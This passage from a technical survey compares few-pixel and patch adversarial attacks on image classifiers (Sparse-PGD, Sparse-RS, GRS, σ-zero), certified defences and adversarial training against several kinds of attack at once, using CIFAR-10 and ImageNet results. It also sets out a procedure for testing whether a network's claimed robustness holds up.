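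The additions lower clean accuracy considerably. Compared with plain 20-step sTRADES, Fast-LS-ℓ0 gains 1.3 points of robust accuracy but loses 7.3 points of clean accuracy. If training time did not matter and all mistakes were equally harmful, Fast-LS-ℓ0 would be the better choice only when more than about 85 percent of inputs were attacks. Its main advantage is therefore that it trains faster.

Smoothing also makes the robust accuracy score more reliable. Plain sTRADES kept more than 80 percent accuracy under Sparse-PGD but only 61.8 percent under Sparse-RS. With both additions, 20-step sTRADES kept 72 to 74 percent under the two versions of Sparse-PGD and 66.1 percent under Sparse-RS. Gradient attacks became more effective even though overall robustness rose, which suggests that the smoother network masks its gradients less.

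The choice of network made a larger difference than the remaining 19 attack steps. Trained with Fast-LS-ℓ0, a small ConvNeXt, a newer type of convolutional network, had 78.6 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against attacks that change up to 20 pixels, compared with 63.0 percent for a ResNet of similar size. A small Swin transformer reached 58.9 percent, perhaps because transformers tend to need more training images than CIFAR-10 provides.

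## How to tell whether a model really resists few-pixel attacks

The CIFAR-10 network that Zhong and Liu trained with sAT looks much more robust under gradient-based attacks than it is. Against 20-pixel changes, it keeps between 75 and 81 percent accuracy under each of five such attacks. The strongest two are the two versions of Sparse-PGD, the attack it was trained on, which leave 75.9 and 75.3 percent. Sparse-RS, a random search that uses no gradients, leaves only 36.2 percent, so it fools the network on more than half of the pictures that survived Sparse-PGD.

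*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested the same network at several pixel limits, using 1,000 or 2,000 test pictures for each:

| Pixels the attacker may change | Accuracy under Sparse-PGD (sparse gradient) | Accuracy under Sparse-RS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 80.4% | 73.0% |
| 10 | 78.6% | 59.2% |
| 15 | 77.8% | 47.2% |
| 20 | 75.4% | 35.2% |
| 30 | 72.0% | 19.5% |

Raising the limit from 5 pixels to 30 lowers the network's accuracy by 53 points under Sparse-RS but only 8 under Sparse-PGD. The small drop under Sparse-PGD shows that it is not using the extra pixels well, which is a clear case of gradient masking.

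### A search without gradients

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues introduced the random search in *Sparse-RS* (2020). It works as follows:

1. Choose k pixels at random and give each a random extreme colour, with every channel at 0 or 1.
2. Swap some of them for other random pixels, again with random extreme colours.
3. Run the network on the new picture. Keep the swap if it brings the network closer to a wrong answer, and undo it otherwise.
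4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the network misclassifies the picture or the queries run out.

The attack swaps fewer pixels at a time as the search goes on. With a limit of 20 pixels and a starting share of 0.8, it first swaps 16 at a time, and the share halves at set points until it swaps only one. Random search suits a pixel limit well because it only has to produce allowed changes and doesn't need a projection or a continuous set to move through. Each query takes a single forward pass.

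A disadvantage of Sparse-RS is that it needs many queries. When Beliaev and colleagues used it to attack their adversarially trained CIFAR network without truncation, with a limit of 8 pixels, the network's accuracy was 52.9 percent after 300 queries, 40.2 percent after 1,000 and 26.4 percent after 5,000. They also used Sparse-RS to retest Analysis by Synthesis, a defence for handwritten digits that runs a long optimisation for every prediction. Its reported accuracy against 12-pixel changes had been 78 percent, but fell to 45 percent after 10,000 Sparse-RS queries.

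### Why training on Sparse-PGD misleads Sparse-PGD

Zhong and Liu's general explanation for masking is that projecting onto a non-convex budget turns updates away from the gradient. This does not explain why masking is so severe in sAT networks, because the budget has the same shape for every network, and Sparse-PGD is stronger than Sparse-RS on ℓ1-trained networks.

The training itself is a more likely cause. It lowers the loss on the pictures that Sparse-PGD produces, which the network can achieve by resisting changes to the most damaging pixels or by making the gradient point to harmless ones. Measurements in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* support the second possibility. On the nine networks trained against dense attacks, the gradient's predicted effect of adding a pixel had a weak positive correlation with the true effect. The correlation was negative on the sAT network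 (−0.29) and the sTRADES network (−0.13), so the pixels that the gradient ranks highest on these two networks tend to do less damage than average.

Sparse-PGD can still succeed when the correlation is negative. The correlation was also slightly negative (−0.09) on an ordinary network, which Sparse-PGD breaks almost completely with 10 pixels. An ordinary network has so many damaging pixels that a poor search still finds enough of them.

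### Sparse-AutoAttack

Since neither kind of attack is reliably stronger, Zhong and Liu combined them in Sparse-AutoAttack. It runs Sparse-PGD with the unprojected gradient, then Sparse-PGD with the sparse gradient, then Sparse-RS, for up to 10,000 steps each. Each attack runs only on pictures the model still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks. All three aim for any wrong class, because Zhong and Liu found that Sparse-PGD did better with one long untargeted run than with the same computation split among target classes.

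Testing a picture that survives all three attacks takes the equivalent of 70,000 forward passes, if each backward pass counts as two. On an Nvidia V100, testing 1,000 pictures on the sTRADES network took 148 minutes, so the full CIFAR-10 test set would take about a day. The three attacks took 146 minutes when run separately, so skipping pictures that were already broken saved no time on this network.

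The ensemble's scores for sAT and sTRADES depend almost entirely on Sparse-RS. At 20 pixels, adding both versions of Sparse-PGD lowers the sTRADES score by only 0.1 points and does not change the sAT score. Zhong and Liu report that accuracy under Sparse-RS was still falling after 10,000 queries, but they considered more queries impractical. Both published scores would therefore probably fall under a better search.

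### Attacks as local search

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* develops such a search by treating every few-pixel attack as a local search. The attack keeps a set of k pixels and a colour for each. A proposal rule generates a change to the pixels or colours, and an acceptance rule determines whether to keep it. Sparse-PGD uses the gradient to propose changes and accepts all of them, while Sparse-RS proposes random changes and accepts only improvements.

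A simple model shows how much the acceptance rule matters. Suppose 50 of a picture's 1,024 pixels are helpful to the attacker, who may change 20 pixels and needs at least 10 of those to be helpful. If the gradient carries no information, an attack that accepts every proposal effectively draws 20 pixels at random at each step. The chance of drawing at least 10 helpful ones is at most 1.4 in 100 million, so the attack would need about 70 million steps or more.

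Now suppose the attack swaps one random pixel at a time and accepts only improvements. If it already has j helpful pixels, the next swap improves the set when it drops an unhelpful pixel and adds a helpful one:

P(improvement) = (20 − j)/20 × (50 − j)/1,004

Finding the first helpful pixel takes about 20 steps on average, the tenth about 45, and all ten about 300. Real pixels are not simply helpful or unhelpful, but this simplified example shows how a search that uses no gradient can beat one that follows a misleading gradient.

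### When the gradient can guarantee an improvement

The gradient can still speed up a search if the attack can check when its predictions are reliable. For a full pixel change, the predicted margin (the correct class's lead over its strongest rival) can be wrong by up to λC/2, where C is the number of colour channels and λ limits how fast the gradient can vary. This error bound comes from adding up how much the gradient can change between the pixel's old colour and its new one. If the predicted fall is larger than λC/2, the margin is certain to fall.

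For example, take a pixel with channel values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and a margin gradient of −0.3, 0.1 and 0.2. To lower the margin as much as possible, the attacker raises the first channel to 1 and lowers the others to 0. The predicted fall is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.47. The bound guarantees a fall only if 3λ/2 is below 0.47, which means λ must be below about 0.31. Nobody knows λ for a real network, so the researchers measured how often the predictions were right.

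### Five rules for using the gradient

The resulting attack, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), swaps pixels as Sparse-RS does but uses the gradient to choose them. It follows five rules:

1. Accept a swap only if the true margin falls. This rule has by far the largest effect. A version of GRS that accepted every swap left the sTRADES network with 87.2 percent accuracy, compared with 58.0 for the full attack.
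2. Choose new pixels by their predicted effect, but follow the ranking loosely. A pixel's chance of selection is proportional to exp(z/T), where z is the number of standard deviations by which its score exceeds the average. With T at 4, a pixel with z = 4 is 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as an average one, and with T at 1 it would be 55 times as likely. On two ImageNet networks, the top 0.1 percent of pixels by predicted effect actually made the attack slightly worse on average.
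3. Follow the ranking more closely when choosing pixels to drop, with T at 1. On the four robust ImageNet networks, the predicted cost of dropping a pixel had a rank correlation of 0.63 to 0.65 with the true cost. For adding pixels, the correlation was only 0.06 to 0.12.
4. Give each new pixel the extreme colour that the signs of its gradient indicate, and spend no further steps on colours. On the nine CIFAR-10 networks trained against dense attacks, this was the best of the eight extreme colours in 26 to 36 percent of cases. Random choice would be right 12.5 percent of the time.
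5. Do not propose the same pixel again until the attack has accepted a swap. The gradient stays the same until then, so the attack would otherwise keep returning to a few favourites. Dropping this rule left the sTRADES network 4 points more accurate.

Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, as in Sparse-PGD, so 10,000 steps take less than half the computation of a full Sparse-AutoAttack run.

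### Whether the earlier scores hold up

The paper compared GRS with Sparse-AutoAttack in 18 settings, 13 on CIFAR-10 and five on ImageNet. It tested one ordinary CIFAR-10 network at two pixel limits, and five ImageNet networks at 50 pixels. The test images were separate from those used to tune the attack. GRS was significantly stronger in eight settings and significantly weaker in one, with no significant difference in the other nine. The table shows five of the CIFAR-10 networks at 20 pixels. The last column shows an earlier version of GRS, about equally strong on CIFAR-10, run long enough to use as much computation as Sparse-AutoAttack.

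| Network | Sparse-AutoAttack | GRS | Both combined | Earlier GRS, 23,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ∞-trained XCiT-S12 | 8.9% | 8.5% | 7.4% | 7.6% |
| ℓ2-trained ResNet-18 | 4.7% | 6.4% | 3.9% | 5.6% |
| ℓ2-trained WideResNet-28 | 13.7% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 10.7% |
| sAT | 35.2% | 34.8% | 31.9% | 32.1% |
| sTRADES | 61.3% | 58.0% | 56.3% | 55.3% |

The scores for sAT and sTRADES fall by 3.3 and 5.0 points when a success by either attack counts. The extra computation is not the main reason, since the long GRS run used slightly less of it than Sparse-AutoAttack and lowered the sTRADES score by 6.0 points. Both networks are still far more robust than any dense-trained network in the comparison. The scores would probably fall further with more steps, because the earlier version of GRS lowered the sTRADES score by another 2.7 points between 10,000 and 23,000 steps. The paper did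 not retest the networks trained with Fast-LS-ℓ0, so their scores of 63.0 and 78.6 percent still come from Sparse-AutoAttack alone.

The paper does not explain why GRS does better than Sparse-RS on sTRADES. On that network, the gradient's rankings are reversed, and the colours it indicates are no better than random ones. Yet the gradient seems to help, because a version of GRS that ignored it left 61.8 percent accuracy, almost the same as Sparse-RS. The gradient may become useful later in the search, which the measurements would miss because they were taken before step 1,000.

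GRS seems to be a strong attack, but the claim that it can replace the Sparse-AutoAttack ensemble is less convincing. Combining the two found more adversarial examples than either alone on all five networks in the table. GRS also needs gradients, so it cannot replace Sparse-RS when they are unavailable. It is reported to be 3.7 to 5 times faster than the ensemble, assuming that every attack in the ensemble runs on every picture. In normal use, later attacks skip pictures on which an earlier attack has already succeeded, which saves a lot of time on networks that are easy to fool.

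### Attacks that look for the smallest change

All of these attacks work within a fixed pixel limit. σ-zero, which Cinà, Villani and colleagues published in 2025, instead looks for the fewest changes that fool the network, so one run gives robust accuracy at every limit. If the smallest changes it finds for five pictures alter 3, 8, 14, 25 and 40 pixels, robust accuracy is 60 percent at a limit of 10 pixels and 40 percent at a limit of 20.

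This makes σ-zero useful for plotting how robustness falls as the limit rises, but it can overstate robustness at any particular limit. In the tests in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, it left the nine dense-trained CIFAR-10 networks with 19 to 37 percent accuracy at 20 pixels, while Sparse-AutoAttack left them with 5 to 14 percent. It left sAT with 78.4 percent and sTRADES with 85.8 percent, so the masking weakens it too. It did much better on ImageNet at 50 pixels, where it matched GRS on two of the five networks.

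Part of the difference may arise because σ-zero minimises the number of altered channel values, while the test limits the number of altered pixels. Changing one channel in each of three pixels alters 3 values, while changing all three channels in two pixels alters 6. The first change is therefore better by σ-zero's measure, although it alters more pixels.

### Certificates

Certificates give a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas attacks give an upper bound. In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2019) obtained certificates against few-pixel changes. Their method classifies many copies of an image, each with all but a small random sample of pixels blanked out, and returns the most common answer.

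The proof comes from counting. Suppose each sample shows s of the picture's N pixels, and the attacker changes k. A sample that shows none of the changed pixels gives the same answer as before. The share of samples that show at least one is:

Δ = 1 − C(N − k, s)/C(N, s)

Here C(N, s) is the number of ways to choose s pixels from N. In the worst case, the attacker turns every affected sample against the correct class. If that class had a share p of the votes, it keeps at least p − Δ, and it still wins if this is above one half. For a CIFAR-10 picture with 50 of its 1,024 pixels visible in each sample, this gives:

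| Changed pixels | Largest share of affected votes | Share the correct class needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.9% | 54.9% |
| 5 | 22.2% | 72.2% |
| 10 | 39.5% | 89.5% |
| 13 | 48.0% | 98.0% |
| 14 | 50.6% | No certificate possible |

To certify a picture against changes to 20 pixels, the method could show at most 34 pixels in each sample, and the classifier would have to recognise the picture from more than 99 percent of those samples. Showing fewer pixels strengthens the guarantee but makes the picture harder to classify. Estimating p also takes thousands of samples per picture, as in randomised smoothing, so every prediction is slow.

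Levine and Feizi certified a median of 8 pixels per picture on MNIST and 16 on ImageNet. A method from the same year that used random noise certified 4 on MNIST and 1 on ImageNet. Later researchers refined these guarantees. For example, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2022) certified a network's top few answers instead of only the first.

These certificates are far below the number of pixels that attacks have needed. On MNIST, an attack on the ablation classifier needed a median of 31 pixels, so the true median lies between 8 and 31. The upper figure may be too high, because Beliaev and colleagues could not test the classifier with Sparse-RS, a stronger attack. A table caption in their paper lists ablation as ineffective when pixels may go far outside the valid range, but they write in the text that they could not run this test either, and the proof does not depend on how far a pixel changes.

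No certificate of this kind covers the published sAT and sTRADES scores. Their classifiers see whole pictures, so the counting argument does not apply.

### A test procedure

These results suggest the following test for a CIFAR-10 network that its designers claim can withstand 20 altered pixels:

1. Use at least 1,000 test pictures that played no part in training or tuning. At 60 percent accuracy, the standard error is then about 1.5 points.
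2. Run both versions of Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS for 10,000 steps each on every picture that the network classifies correctly, and record their results separately. The ensemble's total hides any disagreement between them.
3. Run GRS for 10,000 steps as well, and count a picture as broken if any attack succeeds.
4. Repeat the strongest attack with at least twice as many steps. If accuracy keeps falling, continue or report that it had not levelled off.
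5. Repeat the tests at limits of 5, 10 and 30 pixels, and at one limit so large that the attacker could erase most of the picture.
6. Check every success by running the network again. The answer must be wrong, at most k pixels may differ, and all values must be valid.
7. If the defence adds anything to an ordinary network, such as truncation, design an attack for that addition.

Four results should make a tester doubt a high score:

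- Sparse-RS breaks many more pictures than Sparse-PGD does.
- Accuracy under a gradient attack hardly falls as the pixel limit rises.
- A gradient attack becomes much stronger when it accepts only steps that improve it.
- Some pictures survive even when the attacker can erase most of them.

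## Patches, and training one model against several kinds of attack

Training on scattered pixels gives only partial protection when the altered pixels are next to each other. Zhong and Liu attacked CIFAR-10 networks with a single 5 by 5 patch, which the attacker could place anywhere and fill with any colours. Under this attack, an ordinary network had 1.7 percent accuracy. Their sTRADES network, which was trained on scattered pixels, had 26.7 percent, and a network trained on patches of this size had 55.9 percent.

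### How Sparse-PGD places a patch

For scattered pixels, Sparse-PGD gives every pixel a score and alters the k highest-scoring pixels. For patches, it scores every position where a patch fits. A 5 by 5 patch fits into a 32 by 32 picture at 28 × 28 = 784 positions. The attack selects the highest-scoring positions, up to the number of patches allowed, and adds every pixel those patches cover to the mask. It updates the colours much as before, but in steps a twentieth of the size.

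A position's score changes according to the sum of the estimated effects of the pixels its patch would cover. If a 2 by 2 patch covers pixels with estimated effects of 0.3, 0.1, −0.2 and 0.4, the total is 0.6. Patches may overlap, which wastes some of the budget, but Zhong and Liu found that this hardly matters with fewer than five 3 by 3 patches. The same method works for whole rows, with one score per row, and for shapes such as stars or letters.

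Heshmati and colleagues' attack groups the altered pixels without fixing the number of groups. It adds a penalty for every small window that contains an altered pixel. The windows overlap, so altered pixels that are close together share windows and add a smaller penalty than the same number spread out.

Patch training is older than Sparse-PGD. In 2020, Rao, Stutz and Schiele introduced a version that optimises one patch per picture during training. Their attack updates the patch's colours with gradient steps and also tries short moves, keeping those that raise the loss. If the patch stayed in a fixed place, the network could learn to ignore that place. Sparse-PGD can move a patch to a distant position when that position's score becomes the highest, and it can place several patches at once.

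### How well patch training works

Zhong and Liu trained a separate network for each shape. The table gives accuracy under Sparse-AutoAttack adapted to that shape, except in a CIFAR-10 row, where the figures come from the sparse-gradient version of Sparse-PGD alone.

| Attack | Pixels altered | Ordinary training | Trained on scattered pixels | Trained on this shape |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
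| CIFAR-10, one row | 32 | 1.0% | 54.6% | 77.3% |
| CIFAR-10, two 3 by 3 patches | 18 | 1.7% | 46.7% | 72.3% |
| CIFAR-10, one 5 by 5 patch | 25 | 1.7% | 26.7% | 55.9% |
| ImageNet-100, one row | 224 | 5.2% | 65.8% | 76.6% |
| ImageNet-100, two 10 by 10 patches | 200 | 4.0% | 10.0% | 35.8% |

A single 14 by 14 patch on ImageNet-100 gave similar results to two smaller ones. The network trained on scattered pixels kept 10.2 percent accuracy under Rao and colleagues' attack, and the network trained on 14 by 14 patches kept 39.6 percent under Sparse-AutoAttack.

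Training on scattered pixels protects much better against rows than against patches, although a row alters more pixels. A row is one pixel thick, so every altered pixel has unaltered neighbours above and below. The network may therefore process a row much like scattered pixels, whereas a patch can introduce a small pattern.

The patch-trained networks lost little clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the one trained on 5 by 5 patches reached 89.5 percent, compared with 89.8 for sTRADES and 93.9 for the ordinary network. On ImageNet-100, the patch-trained networks reached 80.0 and 81.6 percent, compared with 83.0 for the ordinary one.

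Their robust accuracy may be too high, because it depends heavily on one attack. On the network trained on 5 by 5 patches, the sparse-gradient version of Sparse-PGD left 56.0 percent accuracy, while the unprojected version and Sparse-RS each left about 73 percent. A tester could check the result by running a short PGD attack at every patch position. Running 20 steps at each of the 784 positions takes 15,680 steps, only about 1.6 times the 10,000 that Zhong and Liu allow Sparse-PGD.

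### A patch is also a few-pixel attack

An attacker who may change any 20 pixels can also use two 3 by 3 patches, which alter at most 18. The best scattered-pixel attacks left the sTRADES network with 55 to 56 percent accuracy at 20 pixels, but the two patches left only 46.7 percent. If Zhong and Liu tested the patches on the same network, as its clean accuracy suggests, its robust accuracy at 20 pixels is at most 46.7 percent.

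The difference is much larger on ImageNet-100, where the sAT network had 61.2 percent accuracy against attacks on 200 scattered pixels but only 10.0 percent against two 10 by 10 patches. Zhong and Liu present the patch results as a limit on how well robustness transfers to unseen attacks. The patches change at most 200 pixels, the limit that the network was supposed to withstand, so the results also show that the scattered-pixel attacks missed most of its adversarial examples. The published 61.2 percent therefore overstates the network's robustness by about 50 points.

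Those attacks probably miss patches because they search pixel by pixel. If several neighbouring pixels have to change together before the network's output changes, a search that swaps single pixels makes no progress with the first few swaps. A patch attack changes the whole group at once and has far fewer options to search.

A test at a fixed pixel limit should therefore include patches that fit within the limit. Networks trained against ℓ1 attacks should be tested on these patches too. Zhong and Liu did not do this, so the size of sTRADES's advantage over ℓ1 training is uncertain. Mixing patches into the training attack might help, as varying the gradient did for sTRADES, but this is untested.

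### When two limits apply together

Some attackers must stay within two limits at once, such as changing few pixels and changing each of them only slightly. A network that resists every change allowed by either limit alone also resists the changes that satisfy both, so in principle this case needs no new defence.

Croce and Hein argue that such changes are more realistic because people are less likely to notice them. In one version of their attack, the allowed change depends on how much the colours vary around the pixel. A colour value x may become anything from (1 − κσ)x to (1 + κσ)x, where σ measures the local variation and κ sets the overall strength. With κ at 0.8 and σ at 0.2, a value of 0.50 may move between 0.42 and 0.58. Where the colour is uniform, σ is zero and the pixel can't change. These attacks still fooled ordinary networks on 50 to 70 percent of pictures, and both ℓ2 and ℓ∞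 training made them succeed less often.

Zhong and Liu tried a similar combination, which they call an adversarial watermark, on an ordinary ImageNet-100 network. Changing a circle of 208 pixels reduced accuracy to 44.2 percent when each value could change by up to 8/255, and to 8.8 percent at 64/255. Changing a letter "A" covering 1,747 pixels reduced accuracy to 2.0 percent even at 8/255.

### Why robustness to different attacks can conflict

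An attacker who can choose between several kinds of change is harder to resist. Union accuracy is the share of pictures that a network classifies correctly under every attack from every allowed budget. Suppose one attack succeeds on 50 of 100 pictures and another succeeds on 40. Union accuracy is 50 percent if the second attack succeeds only on pictures where the first does too, and 10 percent if the two attacks succeed on entirely different pictures.

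In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh prove that robustness to ℓ∞ attacks and robustness to ℓ1 attacks can be incompatible. They reuse the data distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, which has one reliable feature that matches the label with probability p and many weak features whose mean is η times the label. The ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature by up to 2η. The ℓ1 attacker can make changes that total at most 2 across all features, which is just enough to flip the reliable one.

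The conflict follows from comparing two attacked inputs:

1. Take an input with label +1 and let the ℓ∞ attacker shift all its weak features by −2η. The weak features now look like those of label −1, while the reliable feature still equals +1 with probability p.
2. Take an input with label −1 and let the ℓ1 attacker flip its reliable feature. The weak features still look like those of label −1, and the reliable feature now equals +1 with probability p.

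The two results have the same distribution but opposite correct labels, so a classifier that gets some share of the first right gets the same share of the second wrong. The same argument works with the labels exchanged, so the classifier's accuracies under the two attacks add up to at most 100 percent. A classifier that ignores the input does equally well on average.

A classifier that uses only the reliable feature keeps its full accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack but drops to 0 percent under the ℓ1 attack. A classifier that averages enough weak features loses almost no accuracy under the ℓ1 attack but almost all of it under the ℓ∞ attack. The ℓ1 attack in this proof changes a single feature, so the same conflict exists between ℓ∞ attacks and attacks limited to one feature.

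Real pictures may not fit this model, and networks can gain some resistance to both attacks, but the proof rules out any general method for combining the two kinds of resistance without loss. Tramèr and Boneh also point out that an ensemble of two networks, each specialised against one attack, may resist neither.

### Training on the worst attack or on all of them

Tramèr and Boneh tested two simple ways of combining attacks. For each picture, "max" training runs every attack and trains only on the example with the highest loss. This corresponds to an attacker who picks the most damaging option for each picture. "Avg" training uses the examples from all the attacks. If the losses are 1.2 under an ℓ∞ attack and 1.5 under an ℓ1 attack, max training uses the ℓ1 example, while avg training minimises the mean loss, which is 1.35. With both methods, the computation needed to generate the examples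 grows in proportion to the number of attacks.

They trained wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ changes of 4/255 and ℓ1 changes of about 7.8:

| Training | Average accuracy under the two attacks | Union accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ only | 44.9% | 16.4% |
| ℓ1 only | 60.0% | 53.1% |
| Avg | 62.5% | 59.4% |
| Max | 64.1% | 61.1% |

The network trained on ℓ∞ attacks kept 71.0 percent accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack, and the network trained on ℓ1 attacks kept 66.2 percent under the ℓ1 attack. If training on both attacks did not lower accuracy against either, one network could reach 66.2 percent union accuracy. Max training fell about 5 points short of that. The network trained only on ℓ1 attacks came closer to it than might be expected, because it also kept 53.4 percent accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack.

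Average and union accuracy are close for the two combined networks, so most pictures they classify correctly under one attack they also classify correctly under the other. Both networks classified all the attacked training pictures correctly, which suggests that much of the remaining difficulty is in generalising to new pictures.

Combined training failed in a more worrying way on MNIST, where it produced gradient masking even though it used many-step attacks. A network trained against ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks learned the same kind of thresholding as the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Brightening a black pixel has no effect below the threshold, so its gradient there is zero. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attack is allowed to change the pixel enough to pass the threshold, but the gradient doesn't indicate that this would help. The network therefore looked robust under PGD, but its accuracy fell to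 52 percent once gradient-free attacks were added.

### Multi steepest descent

Max training runs each attack separately and compares only the results. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter choose between the kinds of change at every step instead. Their attack, multi steepest descent, works as follows:

1. Compute the input gradient at the current altered picture.
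2. From that picture, take one ℓ∞ step, one ℓ2 step and one ℓ1 step, and project each result onto its own budget.
3. Compute the loss for all three candidates and keep the one with the highest.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps.

The final change always lies within one of the three budgets. The candidates share a gradient, so each step needs one backward pass instead of the three needed for separate attacks.

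Switching between kinds of change can greatly shrink the current change, though. If an ℓ1 change moves 12 values by 1 each, the ℓ∞ projection with a limit of 0.03 would cut each move by 97 percent. The attack may therefore settle early on one kind of change for many pictures. Tramèr and Boneh had warned that searching a union of allowed changes efficiently might be hard when the sets barely overlap.

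It still improved on the simpler methods in Maini and colleagues' tests. On CIFAR-10, with limits of 0.03 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1, union accuracy rose from 40.6 to 47.0 percent. On MNIST it rose from 42.1 to 58.4 percent. Maini and colleagues found that networks trained with the max and avg methods often resisted some attacks well and others badly, and that the balance varied between datasets.

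### Getting ℓ2 robustness from the other two

Training on ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks can also provide some ℓ2 robustness. Croce and Hein proved this in separate work on certified defences, and the linear case has a short proof. Let w be the weights of a linear classifier and m the amount by which its score must fall before the answer changes. An ℓ∞ attack of size ε∞ can lower the score by at most ε∞‖w‖₁, and an ℓ1 attack of size ε₁ by at most ε₁‖w‖∞. If the classifier withstands both, then ‖w‖₁ is below m/ε∞ and ‖w‖∞ is below m/ε₁. For any list of numbers:

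‖w‖₂² ≤ ‖w‖₁ · ‖w‖∞

Therefore ‖w‖₂ is below m/√(ε₁ε∞), and no ℓ2 attack of size √(ε₁ε∞) or less can succeed. With the usual CIFAR-10 budgets of ε₁ = 12 and ε∞ = 8/255, this size is 0.61, which is larger than the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

For a deep network the guarantee holds only where the network behaves linearly, so ℓ2 attacks still need testing. If we don't assume linearity and use only the fact that every change within the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ budgets is harmless, the guaranteed ℓ2 radius shrinks to about 0.22. The result is still a good reason to train against ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks first. In 2022 Croce and Hein published a training method that uses only these two kinds of attack.

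### The newest union results

*S2O* (2026) compares that method with three others on CIFAR-10, using a small ResNet. One is Tramèr and Boneh's. Another, by Jiang and Singh, makes the network's outputs under different attacks more similar. The third, S2O itself, extends Jiang and Singh's method with a penalty on correlations between the network's weights. The first four rows use limits of 2/255 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1, and the last four use 8/255, 1.5 and 12.

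| Method and ℓ∞ limit | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ1 and ℓ∞ only, 2/255 | 87.2% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 55.4% | 55.4% |
| Tramèr and Boneh, 2/255 | 85.6% | 72.1% | 63.6% | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| Jiang and Singh, 2/255 | 86.3% | 73.3% | 64.9% | 59.1% | 59.1% |
| With S2O, 2/255 | 87.1% | 73.6% | 65.3% | 59.9% | 59.9% |
| ℓ1 and ℓ∞ only, 8/255 | 83.5% | 41.0% | 25.5% | 52.9% | 25.5% |
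| Tramèr and Boneh, 8/255 | 74.6% | 42.9% | 35.7% | 50.3% | 35.6% |
| Jiang and Singh, 8/255 | 74.4% | 43.4% | 37.2% | 51.1% | 37.1% |
| With S2O, 8/255 | 74.9% | 43.4% | 37.6% | 52.6% | 37.5% |

Union accuracy in this table nearly equals accuracy under the hardest attack. With the smaller limits it equals ℓ1 accuracy, so practically every picture that withstands the ℓ1 attack also withstands the others. With the larger limits, the ℓ2 attack breaks nearly every picture that any attack breaks. Union accuracy therefore depends on the relative sizes chosen for the limits, and knowing one of the two scores, 59.9 and 37.5 percent, is little help in predicting the other.

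At the larger limits, the method that trains only on ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks has just 25.5 percent ℓ2 accuracy, though it keeps about 9 points more clean accuracy than the others. The ℓ2 limit of 1.5 is well beyond the radius of 0.61 that ℓ1 and ℓ∞ robustness would give a linear classifier.

*S2O* claims state-of-the-art union accuracy, but the improvement over Jiang and Singh's method is 0.8 points in one setting and 0.4 in the other. Differences that small could come from chance variation between training runs.

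Covering several attacks at the larger limits reduces accuracy. In the same study, the PGD-trained ResNet-18 had 82.4 percent clean accuracy and 47.1 percent under AutoAttack at 8/255, while the best combined network had 74.9 and 43.4 percent. The combined network's ℓ1 accuracy of 52.6 percent is also below the 60.3 percent of the ℓ1-trained network in *Mind the box*.

### Adding few-pixel attacks

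None of these combined training methods includes few-pixel attacks. Analysis by Synthesis, the MNIST defence, comes closest. One version was meant to resist few-pixel and ℓ2 attacks, and another few-pixel and ℓ∞ attacks, but neither resisted all three. Sparse-RS later showed that the defence's few-pixel robustness had been overstated.

Max and avg training could include Sparse-PGD without modification, because they use only the finished examples. Ten ℓ∞ steps and 20 Sparse-PGD steps per picture would need about 31 forward and backward passes per update, compared with 11 for PGD training alone. Multi steepest descent would be harder to extend, because Sparse-PGD carries its scores and stored colours from one step to the next, and the combined method would have to keep them through steps where it chooses another kind of change.

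Max training, which uses only the example with the highest loss, could also leave the network with little ℓ∞ training. A 20-step few-pixel attack needs a training limit of 120 pixels to be strong enough, and with that larger limit, the few-pixel example could have the highest loss on most pictures. Avg training, or choosing an attack at random for each batch, would avoid this.

### Choosing a budget for an uncertain attacker

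In Tramèr and Boneh's figures, the ℓ∞-trained network had 71.0 percent accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack and, judging by its average, about 19 percent under the ℓ1 attack. If the max-trained network does equally well under both, at 64.1 percent, then the ℓ∞-trained network is better only when more than roughly 87 percent of attacks are ℓ∞ attacks. The ℓ1-trained network is better only when fewer than roughly 16 percent are. Between those limits, combined training gives the highest accuracy even against attackers who never adapt. The union column gives accuracy against an attacker who picks the more damaging attack for each picture, and there combined training is 8 points better than ℓ1 training and 45 points better than ℓ∞ training.

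This supports combined training when the attacker's method is unknown, but not adding every possible budget. Each budget takes computation, and a large one can dominate the training. In the *S2O* comparison, the best network's accuracy on unaltered pictures falls from 87.1 percent under one group of limits to 74.9 percent under the other, and that loss affects every user even when there is no attack. A budget is worth including if an attacker could plausibly use it and the network does badly against it without specific training. Patches are the relevant attack when the attacker can put a sticker on a sign. An attacker who uploads image files has no such physical restriction, so ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks are a reasonable start.

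Attackers can also combine different kinds of changes. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist either ℓ∞ changes or small rotations and shifts, and it kept 65.7 percent union accuracy. When the attacker could combine a weaker version of each, accuracy fell to 56.0 percent. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes lowered accuracy less, from 61.1 to 58.0 percent. Keeping at least one plausible attack out of training and using it only for testing is therefore worthwhile, since accuracy against that attack is the best available estimate of accuracy against unforeseen changes.
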